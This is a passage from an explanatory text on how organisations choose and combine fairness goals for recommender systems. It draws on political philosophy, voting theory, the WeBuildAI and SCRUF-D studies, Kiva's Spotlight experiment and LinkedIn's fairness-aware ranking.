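Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics puts more weight on the discussion itself. On this view, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free and reasoned exchange. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, a principle is acceptable only if no one could reasonably reject it, and each person's objection is considered separately. If a change makes thousands of lenders' recommendations slightly less relevant but saves one borrower's loan from failing, a contractualist would compare the borrower's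 loss with each lender's loss, not with the lenders' combined loss.

All three theories depend on what people *could* accept under good conditions. A signed agreement is therefore only evidence of this, and it is poor evidence unless the participants were well informed and free to refuse.

Whether a theory about governments applies to a recommender is also debatable. Rawls limited public reason to fundamental political questions in official settings, and explicitly excluded the media and civil society. Citizens can rarely leave their society, whereas a listener can easily cancel a music subscription. The argument for giving people reasons they can accept is stronger when leaving is harder, as it may be for a job seeker with no good alternative to the country's largest job portal.

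In *Lecture I* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar applies political philosophy to platforms and argues that justifying the governing power of algorithms involves proper authority, a legitimate procedure and a substantive justification for what the power achieves. A good negotiation over a fairness goal could help with the first two, but the parties would still need an argument that the goal is good.

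### Five ways an agreement can go wrong

Unequal bargaining power is the most common problem. Suppose a marketplace asks new and established sellers to agree on a share of exposure for newcomers. The established sellers can threaten to move to a competitor, but the newcomers have nowhere else to go. They might settle for 12% because the alternative is 10%. Their consent shows that they prefer 12% to 10%, but it is little evidence that 12% is fair. A company can reduce this problem by deciding that no party may block a change just by threatening to leave, though it can't ignore a real threat.

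People who are absent from a discussion can't refuse the agreement it produces. Kiva's employees may represent borrowers conscientiously, but a borrower might object to something that no employee has noticed. Discourse ethics asks what everyone affected *could* accept, so participants can try to imagine the missing objections. People are bad at this, though, which is why actual discussion is valuable. It would be more honest to treat an agreement reached without some of the affected groups as provisional and to name those groups.

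Injustice can also influence what people ask for. Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* if someone has lowered their hopes to fit their circumstances. A musician who has rarely seen other women succeed may be content with less exposure than a man would accept. Her agreement would then partly reflect the problem the fairness goal was meant to address. But a company that overrules her for this reason treats her as unable to judge her own interests. A better response is to tell her what comparable artists receive, then ask again.

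Even well-informed people may agree on a metric that doesn't address the underlying injustice. Ben Green, in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), argues that formal definitions of algorithmic fairness can lead to reforms that uphold social hierarchies. For instance, a job site that gives equally qualified women and men equal exposure does nothing for women who were shut out of the training needed to qualify. Green proposes a "substantive" approach that accounts for these wider conditions, but accepts that this approach has no single definition and doesn't end disagreement about values.

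Finally, a majority may accept discrimination. If nine out of ten employers prefer not to interview mothers of small children, a vote among employers will favor excluding these mothers. Adding job seekers to the vote might change the result, but a mother's claim to equal treatment should not depend on how many sympathetic people vote.

### Rights as limits on what people may agree

Proceduralists answer the problem of majorities by limiting what can be negotiated. For Rawls, every reasonable conception of justice includes a list of basic rights and opportunities and gives them priority over claims about the general good. Denying someone these rights normally fails the test of reciprocity, because that person, as an equal, has no reason to accept the loss. A platform can therefore rule out some options before the negotiation starts. The mothers' claim to equal consideration would not be negotiable,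 whatever the employers offered in return.

A critic could reply that the rights now provide the justification and the agreement adds almost nothing. This is partly right, because if everyone has to respect certain rights whether they agreed to them or not, agreement can't be the only source of justification. Rawls would say that the rights rest on what free and equal people could accept, but two philosophers who used that test might still produce different lists of rights.

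Rights also leave many recommender decisions open. It would be hard to argue that new sellers have a right to exactly 20% of exposure, or that setting a threshold at 0.88 instead of 0.9 fails to respect people. When several answers are defensible and somebody has to pick one, a fair procedure can give people a reason to follow the answer it produces.

*AGORA* (2026), a design for planning transit routes, expresses a limit of this kind as a formula. Participants score a proposed plan from 0 to 1, and the average must reach a set level. The plan must also pass a separate fairness test, which compares the average result for each subgroup, such as people with disabilities or low incomes, with the average for everyone. The largest gap must stay within a limit on each of three measures. A plan that 90% of participants score at 1 and the rest at 0 averages 0.9, but it still fails if the gap for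 any subgroup is too large.

A lending site could adopt both tests for changes to its ranking. The fairness limit would need its own justification, since a committee might set it so loosely that every popular plan passes. A limit on average gaps also protects groups better than individuals, so it can't replace a rule against treating a particular person worse because of their sex or religion.

### Arguments against democratising these decisions

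*Against "Democratizing AI"* (Himmelreich, 2022) presents five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI. One is that the demand for wider participation rests on weak grounds, and another is that participation is the wrong kind of response to algorithmic injustice. The case of the mothers supports the latter objection, because they need a site that doesn't discriminate and a regulator that enforces the law more than they need to take part in a workshop.

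Participation also takes time, and some people have less of it than others. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues warn that participation could worsen existing inequalities if the most vocal or available people have the most influence. A tortilla maker in El Salvador who works twelve hours a day is less likely to join a video call than a retired lender in California. Participants may also be wrong about facts, as some users of the Chinese platform may have been about prices.

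These are good arguments against putting every metric to a public vote, but weaker ones for leaving the goal to the company. Existing law sets no target for new sellers or local artists, so if nobody else takes part, the company will choose according to its own interests.

A smaller, representative group may be a better compromise. *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes between collecting stakeholders' views and letting a representative sample of the population make the final recommendations after hearing those views. Letting the sample decide on the recommendations has a stronger claim to democratic legitimacy, since interested parties can argue their case without choosing the outcome. For a job portal, the organisers might choose job seekers and recruiters by lot, pay them for several days' work, and have employers, lawyers and engineers give evidence. The portal would have to agree beforehand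 which recommendations it would follow, because otherwise it would only be consulting the group.

Companies should be careful about what they call democratic. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) objects to researchers using the word for any work on voting or social choice, and urges them to take political philosophy seriously. If the nine Kiva employees had voted on a weight for each indicator, the result would have been a staff decision, and calling it democratic would have wrongly implied that borrowers had given the staff authority to make it.

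## Combining several fairness goals by voting and allocation rules

People who negotiate in good faith may still have several fairness goals and no agreed way to rank them. The nine Kiva employees, for instance, chose indicators that they could not combine. An organisation can keep all its goals and adopt a rule that combines them whenever the system makes a recommendation. *Social choice*, the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision, offers many such rules and shows why none is perfect.

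### How majority voting can go in a circle

Suppose three teams at a lending site have to choose between three metrics. One measures whether exposure is equal across regions, another whether it follows borrowers' need, and the third whether it follows their repayment record.

| Team | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional partnerships | Regional equality | Need | Repayment |
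| Borrower support | Need | Repayment | Regional equality |
| Lender relations | Repayment | Regional equality | Need |

Two of the three teams prefer regional equality to need, two prefer need to repayment, and two prefer repayment to regional equality, so a majority will prefer another metric to whichever one the site adopts.

If the teams vote on two metrics at a time, whoever sets the order can pick the winner. A chair who wants repayment to win puts regional equality against need first. Regional equality wins that vote, then loses to repayment. A chair who prefers either of the other metrics can also make it win by keeping it out of the first vote.

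If three people rank three options at random, there is a 1 in 18 chance that their majority preferences form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows, and a recommender has to order hundreds of items.

### Arrow's theorem and the ways round it

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, including majority voting, can meet all four conditions in the table. For each condition, the last column gives a rule that breaks it but meets the other three.

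| Condition | Meaning | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whatever rankings people submit, the group's ranking never goes in a circle | Majority vote on each pair |
| Unanimity | If everyone ranks need above repayment, so does the group | Always use alphabetical order |
| Independence | The group's order of need and repayment depends only on how people order those two | Borda points (explained below) |
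| No dictator | Nobody's ranking settles every comparison regardless of what others think | Always follow the product manager |

The theorem means that every rule has some weakness, and an organisation has to decide which weakness matters least for its purpose. Group decisions are still possible and need not be arbitrary.

One solution is to have each team score the goals. A ranking shows that lender relations prefers repayment to need, but not how strongly. Suppose regional partnerships gives regional equality 10 points, need 8 and repayment 0. Borrower support gives need 10, repayment 4 and regional equality 0, and lender relations gives repayment 10, regional equality 5 and need 0. Need then wins with 18 points, against 15 for regional equality and 14 for repayment. However, the totals are meaningful only if 5 points from one team express as strong a preference as 5 from another. Teams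 can also exaggerate their scores. If lender relations raised its score for regional equality from 5 to 9, regional equality would win with 19, and the team would avoid need, its last choice.

Majority voting can also avoid a circle when people's preferences are *single-peaked*. This is the case if, for example, the options are thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and everyone likes a threshold less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every alternative in a majority vote. The participants in EARN Fairness, who would tolerate gaps of anywhere from 0 to 30 percentage points, could have agreed on a threshold this way. Metrics usually can't be ordered like thresholds, so it makes sense for a group to choose the metric by other means and use majority voting only for the threshold.

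The last way out is to accept a weaker condition. The *Borda rule* gives an option one point for every option a person ranks below it, then adds up the points from everyone. It always produces a consistent ranking (sometimes with ties), but it violates independence. Suppose one person ranks need first, regional equality second and repayment third, and another ranks regional equality first, repayment second and need third. Regional equality wins with 3 points to need's 2. If the site drops repayment from the ballot, need and regional equality tie, although neither person has changed how they rank those two. On a recommendation list, a loan that hardly anyone wants could similarly change the order of two others.

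### WeBuildAI, a vote among models of people

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, used the Borda rule to combine the views of people involved in 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit. When a shop or caterer has surplus food, a dispatcher chooses an organisation such as a food pantry to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. Dispatchers gave 70% of donations to 20% of recipient organisations. Choosing the nearest recipient saves volunteers' time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so poorer neighbourhoods can miss out.

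A dispatcher may handle over 100 donations on a busy day, far too many for stakeholders to vote on. The researchers therefore built a model of each participant's judgement and had the models vote. Some of the researchers had tried this approach on self-driving car dilemmas in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017).

The 23 participants, counting a couple as one, were three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. All but one were white. The people who eat the food did not take part. The nonprofit had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the service worked, so staff of the recipient organisations represented them.

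Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions that asked which of two invented recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in up to eight factors, including travel time, poverty in the area, number of clients and weeks since the last donation. Software then found the weights that best explained the answers:

score = w₁ × travel time + w₂ × poverty rate + w₃ × number of clients + …

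The method allows for some random variation in people's judgements, so a few inconsistent answers don't ruin the model. Fifteen participants also wrote scoring rules by hand. Lee and colleagues later showed them the fitted model and their own rules without saying which was which, along with the predictions each made for 50 new questions. Ten said the fitted model better represented their beliefs, and five chose their own rules.

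The two methods could bring out different values in the same person. One employee's handwritten rules favoured poorer areas, while the model fitted to her answers put more weight on travel time. She chose the fitted model because it was closer to what mattered in practice. A man from a recipient organisation chose his handwritten rules, although they matched 76% of his answers, compared with 90% for the fitted model. He thought policy should come from principles, not case-by-case choices. The way organisers ask people what they want therefore influences such a vote.

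### How the models voted, and what changed

For each donation, every model ranked all the available recipients, and the Borda rule combined the rankings. All but one of the participants whom Lee and colleagues asked thought a stakeholder group's influence should depend on its role, so the researchers averaged the weights participants suggested to set each group's share of the votes. That share was split equally among the group's members.

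| Group | Participants | Votes out of 100 | Votes per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

Participants gave staff the most votes because staff knew the whole operation. Even the donors thought donors should have the least influence. One employee had about five times as many votes as a person from a food pantry, so the label "democratic", used by some participants, needs qualification. The dispatcher still made the final decision. The software displayed the twelve highest-scoring recipients and each stakeholder group's ranking of them.

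Lee and colleagues tested the system by simulating 1,760 donations from March to August 2018. The Gini index of donations per recipient fell from 0.68 under the dispatchers' real choices to 0.42 under the voting system. The half of recipients with the fewest donations received about 20% of the total, up from 5%. The median poverty rate in recipients' areas rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, while the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

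Voting probably explains only part of the drop in the Gini index. Choosing recipients at random lowered it even further, to 0.32, because dispatchers tended to remember the organisations they had used recently, while software selects from the full list. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that participants' values affected the result, since random choice would not favour those areas. The simulation checked opening hours and types of food, but not whether a recipient would have accepted the donation or a volunteer would have collected it.

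Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short trips, but the models volunteers built ranged from one dominated by travel time to one that gave recipients' needs equal weight. One volunteer trusted the nonprofit less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food, although she still considered the collective algorithm fair.

### What followed WeBuildAI

Lee and colleagues planned a field deployment as their next step. The University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects* describes ongoing work on extending the framework to more communities. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests the same kind of Borda vote for governing AI systems assembled from many contributors' models, but doesn't implement it.

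Alexandros Psomas, who co-wrote WeBuildAI, later helped build a deployed system that does not use a vote among models. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes a platform that an Indiana nonprofit has used since April 2024 to match rejected truckloads of food with food banks. The platform compares the food bank nearest the driver's starting point with the one nearest the destination and picks whichever has received less food per person served. The researchers proved that no driver travels more than three times the length of the shortest route through a food bank. In simulations for Indiana, drivers travelled 12% further than that route on average.

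This rule is quick and easy to explain, and it has a guarantee that a vote among 23 models lacks. It also assumes that equal food per food-insecure person is fair, which is one answer to the question WeBuildAI put to stakeholders. That assumption seems reasonable for truckloads going to food banks, but it would be harder to defend where people disagree about whether need, size or distance should count most.

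Fair matching may also not be enough, because a pantry that wins the vote still receives nothing if no driver makes the delivery. *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025), a study with 412 Food Rescue, cites earlier work where algorithms for engaging volunteers led to severe geographical disparities in which donations got delivered.

### Fairness agents for a lending site

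Recommender systems need a different design because each user gets a different list. Aird, Farastu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice*, present one called SCRUF-D, developed with Kiva in mind. It represents each fairness goal by a *fairness agent*, a small program with three functions:

- A fairness metric scores recent recommendations from 0 (totally unfair) to 1 (the goal is met).
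- A compatibility function estimates, also from 0 to 1, how suitable a particular user is for promoting the agent's items.
- A preference function scores the items themselves.

When a user arrives, an *allocation* step decides which agents influence that user's list and how much. A *choice* step then merges their scores or rankings with those of the ordinary recommender, which always takes part. The system records the resulting list and uses this record to compute the agents' metrics when the next user arrives. An agent whose goal has recently fallen behind therefore gets more influence, and one whose goal has already been met gets none.

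Re-ranking with a single goal and a fixed weight applies the same correction to everyone, whereas SCRUF-D can delay promoting health loans until a lender who is open to them arrives. It can also handle goals of different kinds, such as a share of all recommendations for one group and at least one place on every list for another.

### One round with six loans

Aird and colleagues illustrate the process with four agents. One promotes health loans until their share of recommendations matches their share of the catalogue, and another does the same for whichever gender is under-represented. The third aims to put at least one African loan on every list, and the fourth aims to include at least one loan of over $5,000.

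The first lender has made small loans in Central America and the Middle East. The allocation step multiplies each agent's fairness shortfall by the lender's compatibility with that agent, then converts the products into each agent's chance of being picked in a lottery. The fairness scores below come from Aird and colleagues' example, and the compatibility scores are invented.

| Agent | Fairness so far | Shortfall | Compatibility | Product | Chance |
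|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Africa | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Large loans | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Gender | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |

If the lottery picks the health agent, the choice step weights the recommender's scores at 0.75 and the agent's scores at 0.25.

| Loan | Recommender | Health agent | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, Central America | 0.3 | 1 | 0.475 |
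| Clothing, Middle East | 0.6 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Clothing, Central America, over $5,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Health, Africa | 0 | 1 | 0.250 |
| Another clothing loan, Middle East | 0.3 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Agriculture, Africa, over $5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lender sees the top three loans. The Central American health loan has moved from third place to first, and the list also happens to include a large loan. The goals those two loans serve now score 1, gender scores 0.9, and Africa falls to 0.25 because no African loan made the list. If the next lender has the same tastes, the Africa agent has a 75% chance of being picked in the lottery. If it is picked, both African loans score 0.25, and one of them takes third place after a random tie-break. All the agents are then satisfied, so a third lender gets the recommender's list unchanged.

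The African loan appeared on the second lender's list although the recommender had predicted that the lender would have no interest in it. This is a success by the agent's metric, which measures exposure, but the borrower may not receive any money as a result.

The voting rule affects the result even in this small case. Suppose the health agent ranks the two health loans first and otherwise keeps the recommender's order. With the same weights, the Borda rule would put the Middle Eastern clothing loan first and leave the Central American health loan tied for second. Under *Copeland's rule*, which gives a loan a point for each rival it beats in a majority vote, the recommender's 75% of the votes would decide every comparison, so the Central American health loan would stay third and the health agent would have no effect.

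### What the experiments found

Aird and colleagues tested three ways to allocate agents. "Least fair" picks the agent with the lowest fairness score and ignores compatibility, "lottery" works as in the example, and "weighted" lets every agent take part in proportion to its product. They combined these with four choice rules: adding up scores ("rescoring"), Borda, Copeland and *ranked pairs*. Ranked pairs accepts majority victories from largest to smallest, skipping any that would create a cycle.

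One dataset held 110,371 lending actions by 4,005 Kiva lenders, with similar loans grouped because each loan has few lenders. The goals were for 20% of recommendations to be loans over $5,000 and 30% to be loans from the 16 countries with the lowest funding rates. The ordinary recommender scored 0.66 on one goal and 0.04 on the other. Eleven of the twelve combinations raised both scores to about 1, and none of the twelve reduced accuracy.

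The combinations improved fairness without lowering accuracy, possibly because the recommender had little accuracy to lose. It scored 0.007 on a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, and the combinations scored between 0.008 and 0.009. A competing method, Multi-FR, scored 0.026 but fell well short of both fairness goals. Aird and colleagues suspect that their underlying recommender drew on too narrow a range of loans. A better one might show more conflict between fairness and lenders' tastes.

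The other real dataset contained about a million film ratings. The targets were 28% of recommendations for films not in English and 12% for films with women writers or directors. Among combinations that lost no more than 5% of accuracy, the one with the best overall fairness score used least-fair allocation and ranked pairs. It reached 120% of the target for non-English films but only 40% of the target for films with women writers or directors, whose share of recommendations rose from about 1.3% to 4.8%. The overall score rises when the goals are better balanced, but also when one of them is overshot, so an organisation should look at each goal separately.

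Aird and colleagues also simulated 1,500 users who arrived in three waves with different tastes. They added up each goal's shortfall over time, and all three allocation methods kept the total to no more than a tenth of the ordinary recommender's. Least-fair allocation had the smallest shortfall and the largest loss of accuracy, as expected from a method that ignores what users like.

In a follow-up, *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation*, Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024) gave each of three agents a different metric. On the lending data, the agents' goals were to place a large loan near the top of lists, to give loans from poorly funded countries equally useful positions, and to give poorly funded sectors 20% of recommendations. Rescoring did best on both the lending and film data, and on the lending data it raised overall fairness above 0.9 with no noticeable loss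 of accuracy. Borda preserved accuracy somewhat better but improved fairness least.

The simplest rule often matched or beat the more elaborate voting rules, probably because it uses the recommender's actual scores, which rankings discard. With those scores, it can move a loan above one that the user likes only slightly more and leave a strong favourite in place. But these tests used stored data, and Aird and colleagues call their metrics "somewhat arbitrary" because they had not completed the stakeholder consultation needed to choose them. The experiments show that these methods can serve several goals at once, but they don't show whether stakeholders would accept the compromise.

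### Agents for job seekers, employers and regulators

*From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar design for matching people with jobs. One agent would rank the matches from the candidate's point of view, another from the company's and a third from the regulator's. A voting rule would combine the three rankings, and the platform would keep a record so that auditors could see the trade-offs.

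The framework also covers an earlier step, in which a chatbot interviews candidates and extracts their skills. People with the same skill may describe it with different confidence or in a second language, and a biased profile would distort every ranking that followed. Forster and colleagues propose swapping gendered wording in interview transcripts to see whether the extracted skills change. Serious problems, which they call hard constraints, would hold a profile back until someone corrected it. The system would log smaller problems and use them to help set the fairness limits for the final ranking. If the ranking crossed one of those limits, the system would try again with different allocation or voting rules.

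Forster and colleagues propose this system but have not tested it, so they do not yet have evidence on whether candidates would get better or fairer matches. The hard constraints are its most important feature. If the regulator's ranking were only one vote in three, the candidate and company agents could outvote it, but equality law must be followed whatever the other agents prefer. The platform also writes the "regulator" agent itself, and a real regulator may disagree with it.

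Some designers have agents negotiate through language models instead of voting, although a voting rule has the advantage that an outsider can repeat the calculation. *Fair Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in which mediation by a language model could favour marginalised groups, while a voting rule tended to improve overall utility. The comparison included only one voting rule, and Aird and colleagues' results suggest that another might have produced quite different results.

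### Who gains by misreporting preferences

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that under any voting rule that picks one winner, allows any of three or more options to win, and doesn't let one person alone decide the result, someone will sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences.

The Borda rule is easy to exploit. Suppose three employees rank regional equality first, need second and repayment third, while two others rank need first, regional equality second and repayment third. Regional equality wins by 8 points to 7. If the two other employees dishonestly rank regional equality last, its score falls to 6 and need wins. This is risky because, if too many people do it, the option that everyone likes least can win.

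Lee and colleagues think manipulation is unlikely in WeBuildAI because the same model votes on many unpredictable donations. This is convincing for a single donation, but a participant could still favour a type of recipient. For example, someone who runs a large food pantry can give extra weight to the number of clients and benefit a little every week. That person may also sincerely believe that larger pantries do more good, and no voting rule can be used to distinguish this belief from manipulation. One pantry with three votes in a hundred would gain little, but several large pantries together could gain more.

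SCRUF-D assumes its agents report truthfully because one organisation designs them all. Users and providers can still influence what the agents receive. As in personalised re-ranking, users with narrow tastes, whom Aird and colleagues call "bossy", can avoid giving anything up for fairness. The lottery in the example limits this, because the chances always add up to 100%. A lender who seems half as compatible with every agent faces the same lottery. But a lender who avoids health loans, and so lowers their compatibility with the health agent from 0.6 to 0.2, cuts that agent's chance from 60% to 33%.

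Few lenders would bother to manipulate the system, and most wouldn't know how. Providers have more to gain. If health loans get a boost, a lending partner has a reason to list a loan for a pharmacy under "health" instead of "retail". The health agent's metric would then improve without any additional clinic or patient benefiting. A site can discourage this with clear categories and spot checks. It can also require every user's list to contribute at least a little to the site's fairness goals, as Aird and colleagues suggest for bossy users.

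### The dispute over the rule

Before a rule can combine fairness goals, somebody has to decide which goals get an agent. Among the possible concerns that Aird and colleagues list for Kiva, one promotes loans from countries with low funding rates and another promotes coverage of all countries. If both had agents, and a third agent promoted large loans, the two geographic agents would together have two-thirds of the influence whenever all three agents had equal shortfalls and compatibility. Political elections avoid this problem by giving each person one vote, but there is no natural way to count concerns.

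An agent's power also depends on its fairness metric. Allocation compares agents' fairness scores, so it assumes that 0.5 means the same shortfall on every scale, which isn't true of some of the measures that Rampisela examined. An agent whose metric can hardly rise above 0.4 would keep getting priority however well the system treated its group. An agent's target affects its power in the same way. Aird and colleagues set a 20% target for large loans, which made up about 4% of the total, and deliberately chose a high figure to put the system under pressure. A real site would have to explain to everybody else why the target for large loans was five times their share.

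The recommender's own weight is probably the most important setting because it limits the agents' combined effect. Making these decisions takes work as well as authority. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) left SCRUF-D out of its experiments because it would have required designing and calibrating the agents separately for each of four datasets.

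Voting and allocation rules also don't test whether a goal is good. Aird and colleagues acknowledge that someone could write an agent that makes recommendations less fair, and the system would treat it like any other agent. Some goals are also unsuitable for a system that alternates between goals. A list that reinforces a racist stereotype is unacceptable even if the next ten lists don't, so a rule against such lists has to apply every time.

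Moving the dispute to the design of the rule can still be worthwhile. People who will never agree on whether need matters more than repayment may accept a procedure that gives each goal its turn, and they can check the record to see that it does. At 412 Food Rescue, people accepted unequal votes fairly easily, but they shared most of their aims, and Lee and colleagues don't know whether the method would work in a polarised group.

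An organisation could run several rules on the same stored data and show stakeholders the results before they choose. Stakeholders would then know what they were agreeing to, but each party could back the rule that favoured it. Participants in WeBuildAI set the weights by discussing what each group contributed and knew, before anyone had calculated which recipients would gain.

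## Testing the agreed goal in live service and revising it

Comparing several rules on stored data shows how each would have reordered past lists, but not how people would have responded to the new ones. A lender may have skipped a loan because it was unappealing or because it was too far down the page to see, and the records often look the same in both cases. Lenders also react to changes, and those who start seeing loans from an unfamiliar region might welcome them, ignore them or leave.

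Effects can also build up, because clicks influence later rankings. *Finding Fairness with a Fickle Framing* (Shah, 2022) describes how recommending popular music on a service like Spotify keeps it popular. Suppose a song loses 2% of its remaining exposure every week to an equally good rival. A three-week test would show a loss of about 6%, but after a year the loss would be 65%.

### Kiva's stalled loans

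Kiva is one of the few organisations to publish a live test of a fairness measure. Its staff had noticed that lenders fully funded most loans within four days, and that the rest then attracted little interest until they were about to expire, when Kiva promoted them again (Burke, Ragothaman and colleagues, 2022, *A Performance-preserving Fairness Intervention for Adaptive Microfinance Recommendation*).

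The fairness goal was for every loan to take about the same time to fund. Kiva also had a practical reason to help stalled loans, because quicker funding gets money to its lending partners sooner. It estimated that promoting loans that were unlikely to be funded could get about 2,000 more loans funded a year.

The team trained 30 models, one for each day of a listing. The tenth model, for example, estimated the chance that a loan on its tenth day would fail to reach its target that day. The models could use 74 features, including details of the loan and how many people had viewed it. Each day the system scored every loan and drew 100 at random, favouring those most likely to fail. It then showed the 20 highest-scoring of these in a new row called "Spotlighted by Kiva".

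Normally, an algorithm chooses ten of about 20 possible rows for each visitor, based on how often people add loans from each row to their basket. The team switched this algorithm off for a 20-day A/B test in 2021, in which randomly chosen visitors saw one of two versions of the page. One version had a row of loans to groups of borrowers in second place, and the other had the Spotlight row there. The group row was a demanding comparison because it was the second most successful on the site, after the personalised row at the top.

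Anonymous visitors added loans from the Spotlight row 126% more often than other anonymous visitors added loans from the group row. For logged-in visitors, the increase was 38%. The other nine rows showed no significant change, and Kiva made the Spotlight row a permanent option.

### What the basket figures show

The test measured basket additions, but the goal was equal funding time. A visitor who adds a loan still has to pay, and enough other people have to lend before the loan is funded. Even then, funding times become more equal only if stalled loans speed up relative to quick ones. Burke and colleagues chose basket additions because funding decisions have many causes besides the recommender. That is a good reason to judge the recommendation row by basket additions, but the test did not show whether the fairness goal was met.

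Burke and colleagues also published only relative changes, so it is hard to tell how many loans benefited. Suppose anonymous visitors had added one loan from the group row per 1,000 visits, and logged-in visitors had added 50. The 126% increase would then mean about one extra loan per 1,000 visits, and the 38% increase would mean 19.

It is also unclear why the Spotlight row did better. The reason could be that its name suggests Kiva endorses the loans, that it was new, or that it didn't consist only of group loans. Kiva could find out by showing two sets of visitors a row with the same name and position, filled with stalled loans for one set and randomly chosen loans for the other.

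The improvement may have harmed group borrowers, since the test version removed their row. Burke and colleagues describe group loans as often larger and potentially of significant economic benefit, but don't report whether these loans took longer to fund during the test.

Another weakness of the permanent version is that the Spotlight row competes for its place based on basket additions. If lenders tire of it, the algorithm will show it less often, and stalled loans will lose exposure without anyone at Kiva deciding that they matter less. A guaranteed minimum number of appearances would prevent this.

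### Is the trade-off an artefact?

Burke and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy may partly result from testing on historical data. If Kiva rarely showed a stalled loan, few lenders had the chance to choose it, so an offline test will usually count recommending it as a mistake, while a live test gives lenders the chance to choose it.

This explanation is plausible, and the Kiva test partly supports it, since lenders did pick loans that others had passed over. But Kiva's intervention was unusually gentle, because lenders could ignore the new row and the other rows stayed the same. A harder test would move stalled loans up within the personalised row, where each would displace a loan chosen for that lender. Kiva's team avoided changing existing rows partly because doing so might discourage active lenders.

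The claim that fairness and engagement rose together also needs qualifying. Exposure for neglected loans was bound to rise because the team had built the row to show them, so the finding is that this extra exposure did not detectably reduce engagement. The test also ran on a charitable site whose users the researchers expected to be receptive. Without confidence intervals for the other nine rows, readers can't tell how large a loss the test could have missed. Theory also suggests that how much is lost by making recommendations fairer depends on how much users' tastes differ, so other services could get a different result.

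### Why an ordinary A/B test misses providers

Running the same test for longer would not have let Kiva measure funding time, because both groups of visitors could lend to the same loans. A loan that one group funded was funded for the other group too. *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* (Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem. Each consumer can see only one version of a service, but a provider's exposure depends on the versions that all its potential consumers see.

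Their solution is to assign each provider to the old or new algorithm. For each list, the system calculates both rankings, then merges them so that each provider's items appear close to where the assigned algorithm would have put them. The match is approximate because two items may belong in the same position. Scoring items twice also takes more computing. LinkedIn has used the method in a recommender that serves tens of millions of members. However, *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found that this kind of test can mislead when the results of earlier sessions influence later ones.

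A platform can also divide itself into small separate markets, where viewers in the test see only creators in the test. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured the effect of this division by using the same algorithm in every market. With 10% of viewers in the market, cutting the available creators from 70% to 10% reduced the time people spent on new, unfamiliar content by 12.3%. In a market with 2% of viewers and creators, the loss was 29.8%. The effect on the whole feed was about ten times smaller, but experiments on creators often focus on new content. A platform that compared a small test market with its normal service could blame a fairness rule for a loss that the division caused.

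More simply, Kiva could choose at random which stalled loans may appear in the Spotlight row and compare their funding times with those of the other stalled loans. This comparison would overstate the benefit if lenders funded spotlighted loans instead of the others, so Kiva would also need to track total lending and how many loans expired.

### LinkedIn's changing goal

LinkedIn has published more about its fairness goals than most companies, and outsiders have checked one of its results. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a 2018 change to the search tool recruiters use to find candidates. The goal was for the top results to match the gender mix of all candidates who met the recruiter's criteria. LinkedIn chose this goal itself, citing its mission and its customers' interest in diverse talent. The stakeholders whose agreement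 Geyik and colleagues considered essential worked inside the company, on teams such as legal, product and engineering.

The algorithm works down the list and adds a candidate from any group that is about to fall below its share. For example, if 40% of the qualified candidates are women, the top ten must include at least four women.

LinkedIn tested the new ranking for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom got it. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. Among the top 100 candidates, the worse-represented gender had typically been about 23% below its due share, and the new ranking reduced this gap to about 1%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted didn't change significantly. LinkedIn then extended the new ranking to all recruiters. The published figures don't show whether women received more messages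 or jobs.

By 2023 LinkedIn had adopted a different default standard for its AI. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) explains that when a system allocates scarce opportunities, equal scores should predict equal outcomes in every group. In a feature that suggests profiles to view, women formed more connections than men with the same score, so the model was underrating women. Matching the gender mix of search results now belonged to a separate "product equity" strategy, because LinkedIn didn't want AI engineers to decide such trade-offs alone. This makes responsibilities clearer, but an AI team can meet its standard while women remain under-represented. LinkedIn acknowledges that the standard may preserve the status quo.

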